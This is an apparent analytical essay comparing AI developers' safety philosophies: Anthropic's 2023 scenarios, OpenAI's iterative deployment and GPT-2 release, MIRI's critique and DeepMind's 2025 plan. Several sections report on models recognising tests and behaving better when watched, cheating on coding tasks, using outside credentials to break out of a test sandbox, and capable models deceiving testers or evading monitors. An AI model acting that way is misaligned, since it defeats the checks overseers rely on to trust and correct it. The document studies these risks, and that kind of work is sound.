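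Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Anthropic reasoned that if these laws continued to hold, a 1,000-fold increase in computing power would produce a bigger improvement than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That felt to many of its staff like enough for human-level performance on most tasks, though Anthropic admitted that this judgment relied on intuition. It thought that evidence available to anyone supported a chance above 10 percent of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The 10 percent figure was a minimum and left out improvements in algorithms. Anthropic thought its overall picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong.

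The forecast is well argued, and outsiders can dispute its figures one by one. But it doesn't establish how much warning there will be, because Anthropic also believed that particular abilities can appear suddenly even when overall performance improves smoothly. One reader pointed to an Anthropic paper in which models went from answering almost no three-digit addition problems correctly to answering about 80 percent correctly with a slight increase in size.

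Asked a similar question, an Anthropic researcher said that abrupt changes tend to be spread over roughly a tenfold increase in computing power, though he would not rule out much faster ones. If computing power grows fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. That could give developers useful warning if they trained and tested several models along the way. A developer that went straight to a model ten times larger would see only what came before and after the change.

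The reader who raised the addition result thought it was a reason to stop. They argued that if Anthropic expected larger models to surprise it, it should work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and show that it could predict less frightening abilities, before building more. In 2026, another reader called this a missed opportunity, because recent improvements are too diffuse to isolate the way addition was. Anthropic would presumably answer that researchers could not have learned about larger models without building them. That is true of the next model, but it doesn't justify building it at any particular speed.

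Anthropic also expected AI to speed up AI research, which would make the transition "especially swift". Its evidence in 2023 was thin, mainly that coding models already made its researchers more productive. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. If safety research does not speed up as much as other AI research, this would leave less time to correct mistakes.

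### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It divided the possibilities into three scenarios and said what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as Constitutional AI and training on human feedback are already largely sufficient. The remaining risks are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly help useful applications arrive sooner, and the company might turn to advising policymakers.

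In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, develop safer training methods and spread them to other developers. It hoped to handle the easier versions of this scenario by improving Constitutional AI and similar methods, and thought interpretability was the most promising approach to the harder ones.

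In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, the world would halt AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios, but one of its researchers said on a forum that staff views averaged out to a close to even spread across them. He added that anyone who gave the pessimistic scenario about a one-third chance should find that terrifying, and that no one should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. In the document, Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had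 sufficient evidence that it was not.

This rule is stricter than anything in Altman's post because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient or who would judge it. It promised to make public commitments about when it would develop stronger models, and these became its scaling policy. Anthropic gave little support for its plan to correct course, and it did not explain the most difficult part, which is getting other developers to halt. A halt by one company would do little in a world where nobody can control advanced AI.

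The alarm that came also differed from the one Anthropic had described. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and that the policies Anthropic had been asking for were not enough. His main example was the threat that a new Claude model posed to cybersecurity. People can see that danger in what a model can do, but it is much harder to get evidence that an apparently well-behaved model cannot be trusted.

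### When the worst case looks like the best

Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model might behave well only when it expects people to be checking, so it warns that the worst case might look like the best.

Passing safety tests can make some bad scenarios less likely without making the worst one less likely. As an invented example, suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely. A new model has a 90 percent chance of passing its safety tests in the optimistic scenario, and a 45 percent chance in the intermediate one, where problems are real but visible. In the worst version of the pessimistic scenario, where the model only appears safe, the chance is again 90 percent. If the model passes, the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios each rise from 33 to 40 percent, while the intermediate one falls to 20 percent.

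In that scenario there may be no warning time, because the first detectable sign comes when the model can already do severe harm. Gradual release would not help much, because users also see only the model's behavior. It would help more in the other scenarios, which worried Anthropic less.

This is why Anthropic wanted to use interpretability to tell the cases apart. If researchers could read what a model was computing, they would not have to rely on its behavior. Anthropic compared this to reviewing the code of an untrusted program, and hoped it might one day provide "strong guarantees of safety". The company thought telling the best case from the worst was nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

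To continue the example, suppose an interpretability test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models and misses 20 percent of those that only appear safe. If a model passes, the odds of the best case against the worst improve from even to 4.5 to 1. That would be valuable, but far from a guarantee. The miss rate is also hard to know. Researchers can measure it on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but those may be easier to catch than a model that went wrong by itself.

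Anthropic called interpretability "a big, risky bet" and cited early results in support of it. Its researchers had found understandable mechanisms in image models and small language models, including one that seemed to explain much of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. These results suggest that the research could succeed, but not that it would succeed in time. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes from April 2023, Andy Matuschak found the results interesting but doubted, given the pace so far, that they would help much before AI caused massive disruption.

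Models may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which is a better reason for hope. The Anthropic researcher who answered questions on the forum suggested looking for clumsy attempts in smaller models, or early in the training of large ones. If he is right, developers would get some warning even in the worst scenario. Anthropic's research on today's models can help with much stronger ones only if something like this is true.

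### What researchers can tell in 2026

Anthropic's fear about tests has partly come true. Its models now often recognize when they are being tested, which can change their behavior. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported cases in which the model recognized a web research test while taking it. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized", so researchers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

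Interpretability lets researchers look for awareness of being tested that a model does not mention. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to examine transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behavior. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

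cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, accepted that the company had made a serious effort to measure the problem but objected that it had left out the most useful result. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, outsiders can't tell how far to discount a good score.

Researchers can try to measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal signals that correspond to it and running the tests again. When they did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, misaligned behavior became more common, which suggests that its ordinary scores were too favorable. The same technique had little effect on misalignment in another model, possibly because that model behaved consistently or because the suppression was incomplete.

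*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which the model is told that it is being tested. Fable 5.2, the version of the November model open to all users, was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Without any hint that it was being tested, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

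peralice called the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single hint that the author chose because it seemed the most telling. Cheating on a programming task is also a long way from the hidden goals Anthropic feared in 2023. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model, and seemed no more honest than Opus 5.5 on work that did not look like a trap. Someone who saw only the benchmark would have overestimated the improvement.

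Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by going outside that environment. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newest models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic conceded that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. But recognizing tests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 percent, with less test awareness on Anthropic's measure.

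Interpretability can detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning. In Mythos 5, it also showed that the model internally represented some destructive actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Researchers could not have learned either of these things from behavior alone. But neither finding amounts to the code review Anthropic hoped for, which would show that a model has no dangerous goals.

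Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claimed that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, was "very unlikely". It based this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. Each kind of evidence alone supported a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they fail independently. But Anthropic listed two limitations that could undermine several of them at once: models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

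In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The increase counts in its favor, since a company that only wanted reassuring results would not have made it. thezvi tentatively agreed with "low" for Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic ultimately decides whether a model crosses a risk threshold based on "vibes". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as writing in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Under its 2023 rule, Anthropic should still be acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true.

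### One more company in the race

Anthropic warned in 2023 that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy AI they cannot trust. It wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, and it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. But it did not discuss in "Core views on AI safety" how founding another frontier company would affect the race. It came closest when it wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. This treats the speed of progress as something Anthropic does not influence, although it is one of the companies that set it.

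Anthropic later stated the missing premise in a passage quoted by the online commenter kouteiheika. It called its position a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The blogger Dubach separates the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway from a further claim about competing on safety, and thinks the argument depends on the second. In the passage, Anthropic asserts only the first.

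Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, another strong competitor could make it come sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Alexander thought OpenAI's chatbots had this effect. Anthropic's safety work would have to make up for any lost preparation time before it did any net good.

Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all be under pressure to accelerate, and that any claim that the company would resist needed a long justification. He also thought Anthropic had given no reason for other developers to pay attention to its safety research. He quoted a critic at Lightcone, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, who thought the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders to behave better than others when it mattered. The critic wrote that without that trust, Anthropic was just "adding another player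 to an AI arms race".

One forum reader guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had heard about or seen Claude. If so, a company can speed up a race with a model it has not released. Another reader asked whether Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI and DeepMind did. This is a good test of the argument, because "coming regardless" would no longer be a reason to continue if the other leading developers stopped.

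The best defense of staying in the race is that leaving would achieve little. The other companies would carry on and might hire the same researchers. One machine-learning expert who had given up work on capabilities about ten years earlier wrote that it was very hard to tell how much difference this had made. A company at the frontier can also push for regulation and, as *The Checklist* argued, show competitors that strict safety rules are compatible with commercial success, which an outside research group could not prove.

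Some evidence suggests that Anthropic uses its position this way. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin in October 2026 by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including supporting SB 53 and chip export controls, aggressively filtering biology requests, and delaying one of its Mythos models. thezvi agreed that the disadvantages were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions. These decisions partly answer Matuschak's objection about incentives, but they do not show that the benefits outweigh any speed Anthropic has added to the race, which nobody has measured.

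Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a comment he attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

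## OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment", March 2025

Anthropic explained why safety researchers need powerful models but barely explained why the public should have them. OpenAI tried to explain that on a web page it published in March 2025. It based its case on a theory about how AGI will arrive, whereas in 2023 Altman had defended gradual release largely as a way to cope with an unpredictable future.

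### From one moment to a series of systems

OpenAI wrote that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now views the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If AGI arrives in a leap, no earlier system resembles it much, so a developer can only practice for it, by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. If AGI arrives in steps, a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI concluded that in this second case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

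OpenAI asserted that progress is continuous without explaining why it had changed its view. It cited no measurements or results, and came closest to offering evidence when it remarked that models had been growing steadily more useful over the years. Google DeepMind gave arguments for a similar assumption a month later.

Past progress may also have been less steady than OpenAI claims. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible jumps. OpenAI described models that reason step by step as a "new paradigm". But Mowshowitz was reporting what had felt like jumps, so his list is not much better supported than OpenAI's claim.

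### Why continuity is not enough

Even if OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, it doesn't follow that releasing models helps safety. A company can learn from its current system by studying it in a laboratory, so OpenAI also needs to show that release teaches something that testing does not. It argued that real use reveals threats and that society adapts by using the technology. Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI gave no example of a threat it had discovered only after release.

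Danger can also increase suddenly as capability improves smoothly. In a hypothetical cyberattack with 50 steps, a model must get every step right to succeed. Three successive models get each step right 90, 95 and 99 percent of the time. The first completes the attack about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50), the second 7.7 percent and the third 60.5 percent.

Someone who measured the models' reliability at each step could have predicted this. Continuity helps people who take such measurements more than people who learn from release, because anyone waiting for users to carry out attacks would have seen very few with the first model and might have relaxed.

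Releasing a system can also speed up development of the next one. OpenAI called ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected discontinuous progress saw its release as bad for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. thezvi replied that ChatGPT mainly mattered because it set off a rush of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Those effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, so someone could accept what OpenAI wrote about continuity and still think ChatGPT made the world less safe.

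Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

GPT-2 was OpenAI's example of caution from the period when the company viewed AGI development as discontinuous. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write a page or more of coherent prose. But only about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

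OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It published a technical paper and a version of the model about one-twelfth the size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, including fake news articles, impersonations, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce its work. It thought withholding the model would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted the decision might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

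Academic language researchers mostly reacted badly, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity.

The February announcement did not mention a series of releases. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of its stance. The table shows each stage alongside what OpenAI said at the time about other developers. The credibility scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate text from the three larger models.

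| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 | What OpenAI said about other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score given | Some could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many could already train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Larger models had come out since August |

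The last increase in model size added only 0.19 points to the credibility score, compared with 0.65 for the increase before it. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. Staged release worked as intended here, because comparing model sizes informed a decision.

In August 2019, OpenAI cited research in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

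Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of text from the largest model, but the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 posts a day on a website that receives a million human-written posts daily.

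By November OpenAI had still seen people only discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Others had released larger models by then, so the final wait did less to protect against misuse than to give the field a complete example of staged release, which OpenAI said was why it had kept to its plan.

### The people who copied GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on computers that Google let him use. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros in cloud costs. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

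Leahy changed his mind after people argued with him. In *Addendum*, he also reported that his copy was much weaker than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 43.79 on a standard test using Wikipedia text, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model. He suspected that it wrote no better than OpenAI's smallest version.

The Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 before its full release came much closer. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling did the work, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. They released the model because they thought many others could also replicate GPT-2, and because such models help to detect machine-written text.

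Other developers followed OpenAI's example. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face adopted a similar staged approach, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But one group that disagreed was enough to make a similar model public.

Withholding GPT-2 could only delay access to models like it, and OpenAI had claimed no more than that. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20, or 1/2,500 of what the Brown students' model cost. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Those aims are close to the benefits that OpenAI now attributes to iterative deployment.

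### Was it outsized caution?

In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that belonged to its earlier view of AGI as discontinuous. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. Nolan quoted him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage wrote that "none of it" had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

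The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, and OpenAI offered no evidence for its own account of its motives. Its stated reasons at the time were about spam, impersonation and fake news, and it said nothing about a sudden leap to AGI. In OpenAI's favour, it was partly preparing for stronger systems, and it wrote in November 2019 that it hoped the test case would be useful to developers of "future powerful models". But that preparation would make sense whether those models arrived gradually or suddenly, so it doesn't show that OpenAI expected a sudden leap.

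Brundage overstated his case a little, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in February without announcing any schedule for the larger versions. It would be more accurate to say that the decision to withhold the model turned into iterative deployment. OpenAI may have accepted part of his criticism. In the version thezvi quoted, OpenAI said it "didn't release the model", while the page now says it "initially" didn't.

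Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that people who raised concerns would look alarmist and need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company stopped shipping products. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI did not state such a rule. It wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", which implies acting on incomplete evidence. But a company that acts early will sometimes act against risks that never materialize, and OpenAI presented its best-known early action, its caution over GPT-2, as a mistake about the nature of progress. In 2026, Altman likewise called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". Staff who remember these statements might reasonably hesitate to warn about the next risk.

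thezvi made the case for the original decision. Critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. No one knew what would happen. The answer turned out to be "nothing", but iterative deployment is meant to let a developer find that out while it can still turn the model off. The concerns look silly only in hindsight.

Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in an essay that Willison summarized. Clark compared AI risk to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but still very unlikely to predict when. If dangers are that hard to time, a developer has to choose between false alarms and late ones. GPT-2 was a false alarm with fairly minor consequences, since most people waited nine months for a model that often wrote nonsense.

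### MIRI's objections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The response begins by discussing OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". The author suspected that OpenAI meant slow and gradual, because progress that is continuous in the usual sense can still be fast, which is not reassuring.

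But OpenAI also expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. The critic took this to mean centuries of change in a few years, which would not be gradual. That goes further than OpenAI did, since it said when the transformation would begin but not how long it would take. The omission is a problem for OpenAI because the time available for course correction depends on how long the transformation takes. The criticism that OpenAI never said how fast it expects progress to be is correct, and the page doesn't address warning time either.

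MIRI's author also objected to how OpenAI treats uncertainty. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and says it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The author replied that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, the obvious response to uncertainty is to wait. People can also learn from existing evidence without building a superintelligence, the author argued, because the history of life on Earth suggests that more intelligent species gain a large advantage over others. The author compared OpenAI's language to advertisements in which tobacco and oil companies stressed scientific doubt about the harm their products caused.

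The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those companies were playing down a danger that OpenAI openly acknowledges, and OpenAI's word "just" allows some role for theory. But the central point is sound, because an experiment reduces uncertainty only if people survive it and can respond to the result. Uncertainty therefore supports release when mistakes are reversible and counts against it when they might not be. thezvi similarly argued that it would be strange to "embrace" serious doubt about a deployment's safety by deploying anyway. OpenAI asserted that its approach suits an uncertain world but did not discuss irreversible mistakes in that context.

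The third objection is to the plan to use AI to make later AI safe. MIRI's author called this dangerous because nobody knows how to build an AI that can solve the problem, or one that reliably tries to. An AI able to solve it might also be able to cause a catastrophe. The author argued that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or how far apart those two levels are, so a company trying to build an AI that can do the first could build one that can do the second without realizing it.

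As evidence, OpenAI cited its earlier work showing that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work, and that o1 could use its reasoning to improve its own alignment. The author replied that OpenAI had published the first result in June 2022, a year before it announced that its existing techniques would not work on superintelligence. But that announcement concerned methods that rely on human supervision, which AI-written critiques are meant to strengthen, so the dates don't show that the critiques have failed to do this. OpenAI's claim counts as argued, but its evidence comes from systems that people could still check.

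### When several safeguards fail together

OpenAI plans to survive mistakes through defence in depth, which stacks safety training, testing, monitoring and security so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. thezvi approved of this but warned that a very capable model could defeat several layers with the same skills. If training failed to make the model safe, the model might also be able to deceive testers and evade monitoring. He thought four extra layers might add no more protection than one.

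As an invented example, suppose that safety training and four further layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they all fail independently, all five fail in one case out of 100,000. If the four further layers always succeed or fail together, but independently of safety training, all five fail in one case out of 100, making an accident 1,000 times as likely.

This relates to thezvi's main disagreement with OpenAI, which is about phase changes, points at which precautions that used to work stop working. He expected safety methods to break down at about the same time as models became much more dangerous, because rising capability causes both. A long record of safe releases would then be weak evidence that the next one is safe. He gave reasons for this prediction but no evidence that it had happened, and much the same is true of OpenAI's expectation of smooth progress.

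He still supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, as long as developers also used it to work out when to stop. He thought OpenAI and other developers chose it mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case supported the same choice more or less by coincidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also noted that the new view fitted the company's commercial strategy. The view could still be true, but OpenAI's reluctance to give evidence for it makes the overlap with its commercial interests harder to ignore.

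### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI anticipated several of these objections. It wrote that using AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven" and that new evidence could change its approach. It also warned against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without further work. The page is therefore more careful than its argument about continuity suggests, though OpenAI didn't say what evidence would change its approach or what it would do differently.

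OpenAI also expected that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits. In those cases, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Nolan noted that OpenAI had not mentioned staged deployment. But limiting access to trusted users is much the same idea, and it is close to what OpenAI did when it shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with research partners.

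A company that restricts access has to decide whom to trust. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI did not propose anything similar.

Releasing only what an AI has produced would also lose much of the benefit of gradual release. People would receive a new medicine or program without gaining any experience with the system that made it. OpenAI would keep learning about that system while society fell behind. The case for gradual release therefore no longer applies once models are too dangerous to release, which is also when people most need to be prepared.

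### Rivals

OpenAI wrote that no single organization could make AGI safe and that many solutions would need "complex coordination and shared responsibility". It also warned that authoritarian countries might pull ahead of democratic ones. But it did not discuss competition between AI companies or repeat Altman's 2023 warning that deployment could accelerate an unsafe race.

This leaves a gap in OpenAI's plan for people to supervise AI agents and be able to shut them down. thezvi expected competition to work against human supervision, because companies will remove people from a process once those people slow it down without improving the result. A developer that insists on supervision would then be selling a slower product.

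OpenAI dealt with rivals more directly in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and releasing potentially dangerous models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new rules allowed it to release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

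When OpenAI announced the change, it said that before making any adjustment it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a second dangerous model adds little risk when people can already use the first. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude after other public models had nearly caught up. The argument may be right about any one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard and the others are only slightly more careful. Each adjustment could look harmless while safeguards weakened across the industry. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned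 of a race to the bottom.

In the same update, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, relying instead on usage rules and on monitoring after release. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because such risks are hard to test for in advance. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake. Monitoring after release can catch a crude propaganda campaign, but it is less suited to catching manipulation that victims don't notice.

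### A plan to release nothing until the end

Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the 2019 announcement, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which its founders said would protect their work from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. The plan removes the need for revenue from each release, but it also gives up whatever the public and outside researchers could learn from weaker models. The founders said they could keep safety ahead of capabilities but did not explain how they would know whether they had.

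In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, but now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, so they need to see powerful AI to take it seriously. He also said that his company might change its plan, and that it would release even a superintelligence gradually.

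His change of mind is notable because he had built a company around the opposite approach. The change supports OpenAI's claim that people adapt by encountering AI. It is weaker evidence that a developer can make a superintelligence safe by learning from weaker models, since a demonstration can convince people that a system is powerful without showing anyone how to control it.

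## Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", April 2025

OpenAI asserted in March 2025 that AI progress is continuous. A month later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a version of this claim in a 145-page paper, with evidence that critics could check. Their subject was preventing severe harm from AGI, and they wrote little about why a company should release its models. But their plan to find and fix problems one model at a time depends on warning time and course correction, as gradual release does.

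### Risks to watch and risks to prevent

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommended a strategy they called "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a product in stages, watches for harm through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), and adds precautions for the problems that appear. They warned that premature rules can backfire, citing airline deregulation, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe.

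The strategy fails for severe harms, which Shah and colleagues defined as incidents that significantly harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they could not try it and see. But precautions against something nobody has observed rest on little evidence and may do more harm than good. Shah and colleagues called this the evidence dilemma. As a compromise, they chose to prepare for dangers they could foresee from the next few rounds of improvement and put off the rest until researchers know more. The dangers they put off include superintelligence and goal drift, in which a model's reasoning during use changes what it is trying to achieve.

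Goal drift is an example of how quickly such a judgment can go out of date. Shah and colleagues thought it was not an immediate danger, partly because AI was still bad at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and wrote that developers should keep monitoring this ability. thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, suspected in 2025 that they were already wrong. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5 percent on the original version. A model can solve puzzles without its goals drifting, but one of the reasons for waiting to address goal drift no longer holds.

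### The five assumptions

Shah and colleagues listed five assumptions about how AGI will arrive, and explained how each one shaped their plan.

| Assumption | Main support | What it does for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach: learning and search, with more computing power and data | Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and could keep doing so until 2030 | Researchers can concentrate on safety methods that fit today's models |
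| AI will not stop improving at human level | AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | People will need AI to help them supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Forecasts disagree widely | Safety methods must be ready to use at short notice |
| AI that does research might speed up its own development | Economic models, data on software progress and surveys of researchers | Safety research must speed up too |
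| Capabilities grow without large jumps relative to inputs (approximate continuity) | The history of technology and results on benchmarks | Developers can test the plan on each model and prepare only for the next few steps |

All five count as argued. Shah and colleagues also considered what happens if the first is wrong. If the current approach stops working, their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If something better replaces it, they will have to rethink the plan completely.

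How easily that could happen depends on what counts as the current approach. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan interviewed Albanie, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked mainly on the paper's assumptions. Albanie said that abandoning transformers, the design behind today's language models, would not violate the assumption, but uploading human brains would. An assumption this broad is likely to hold, but it gives less guidance about which safety methods will still work.

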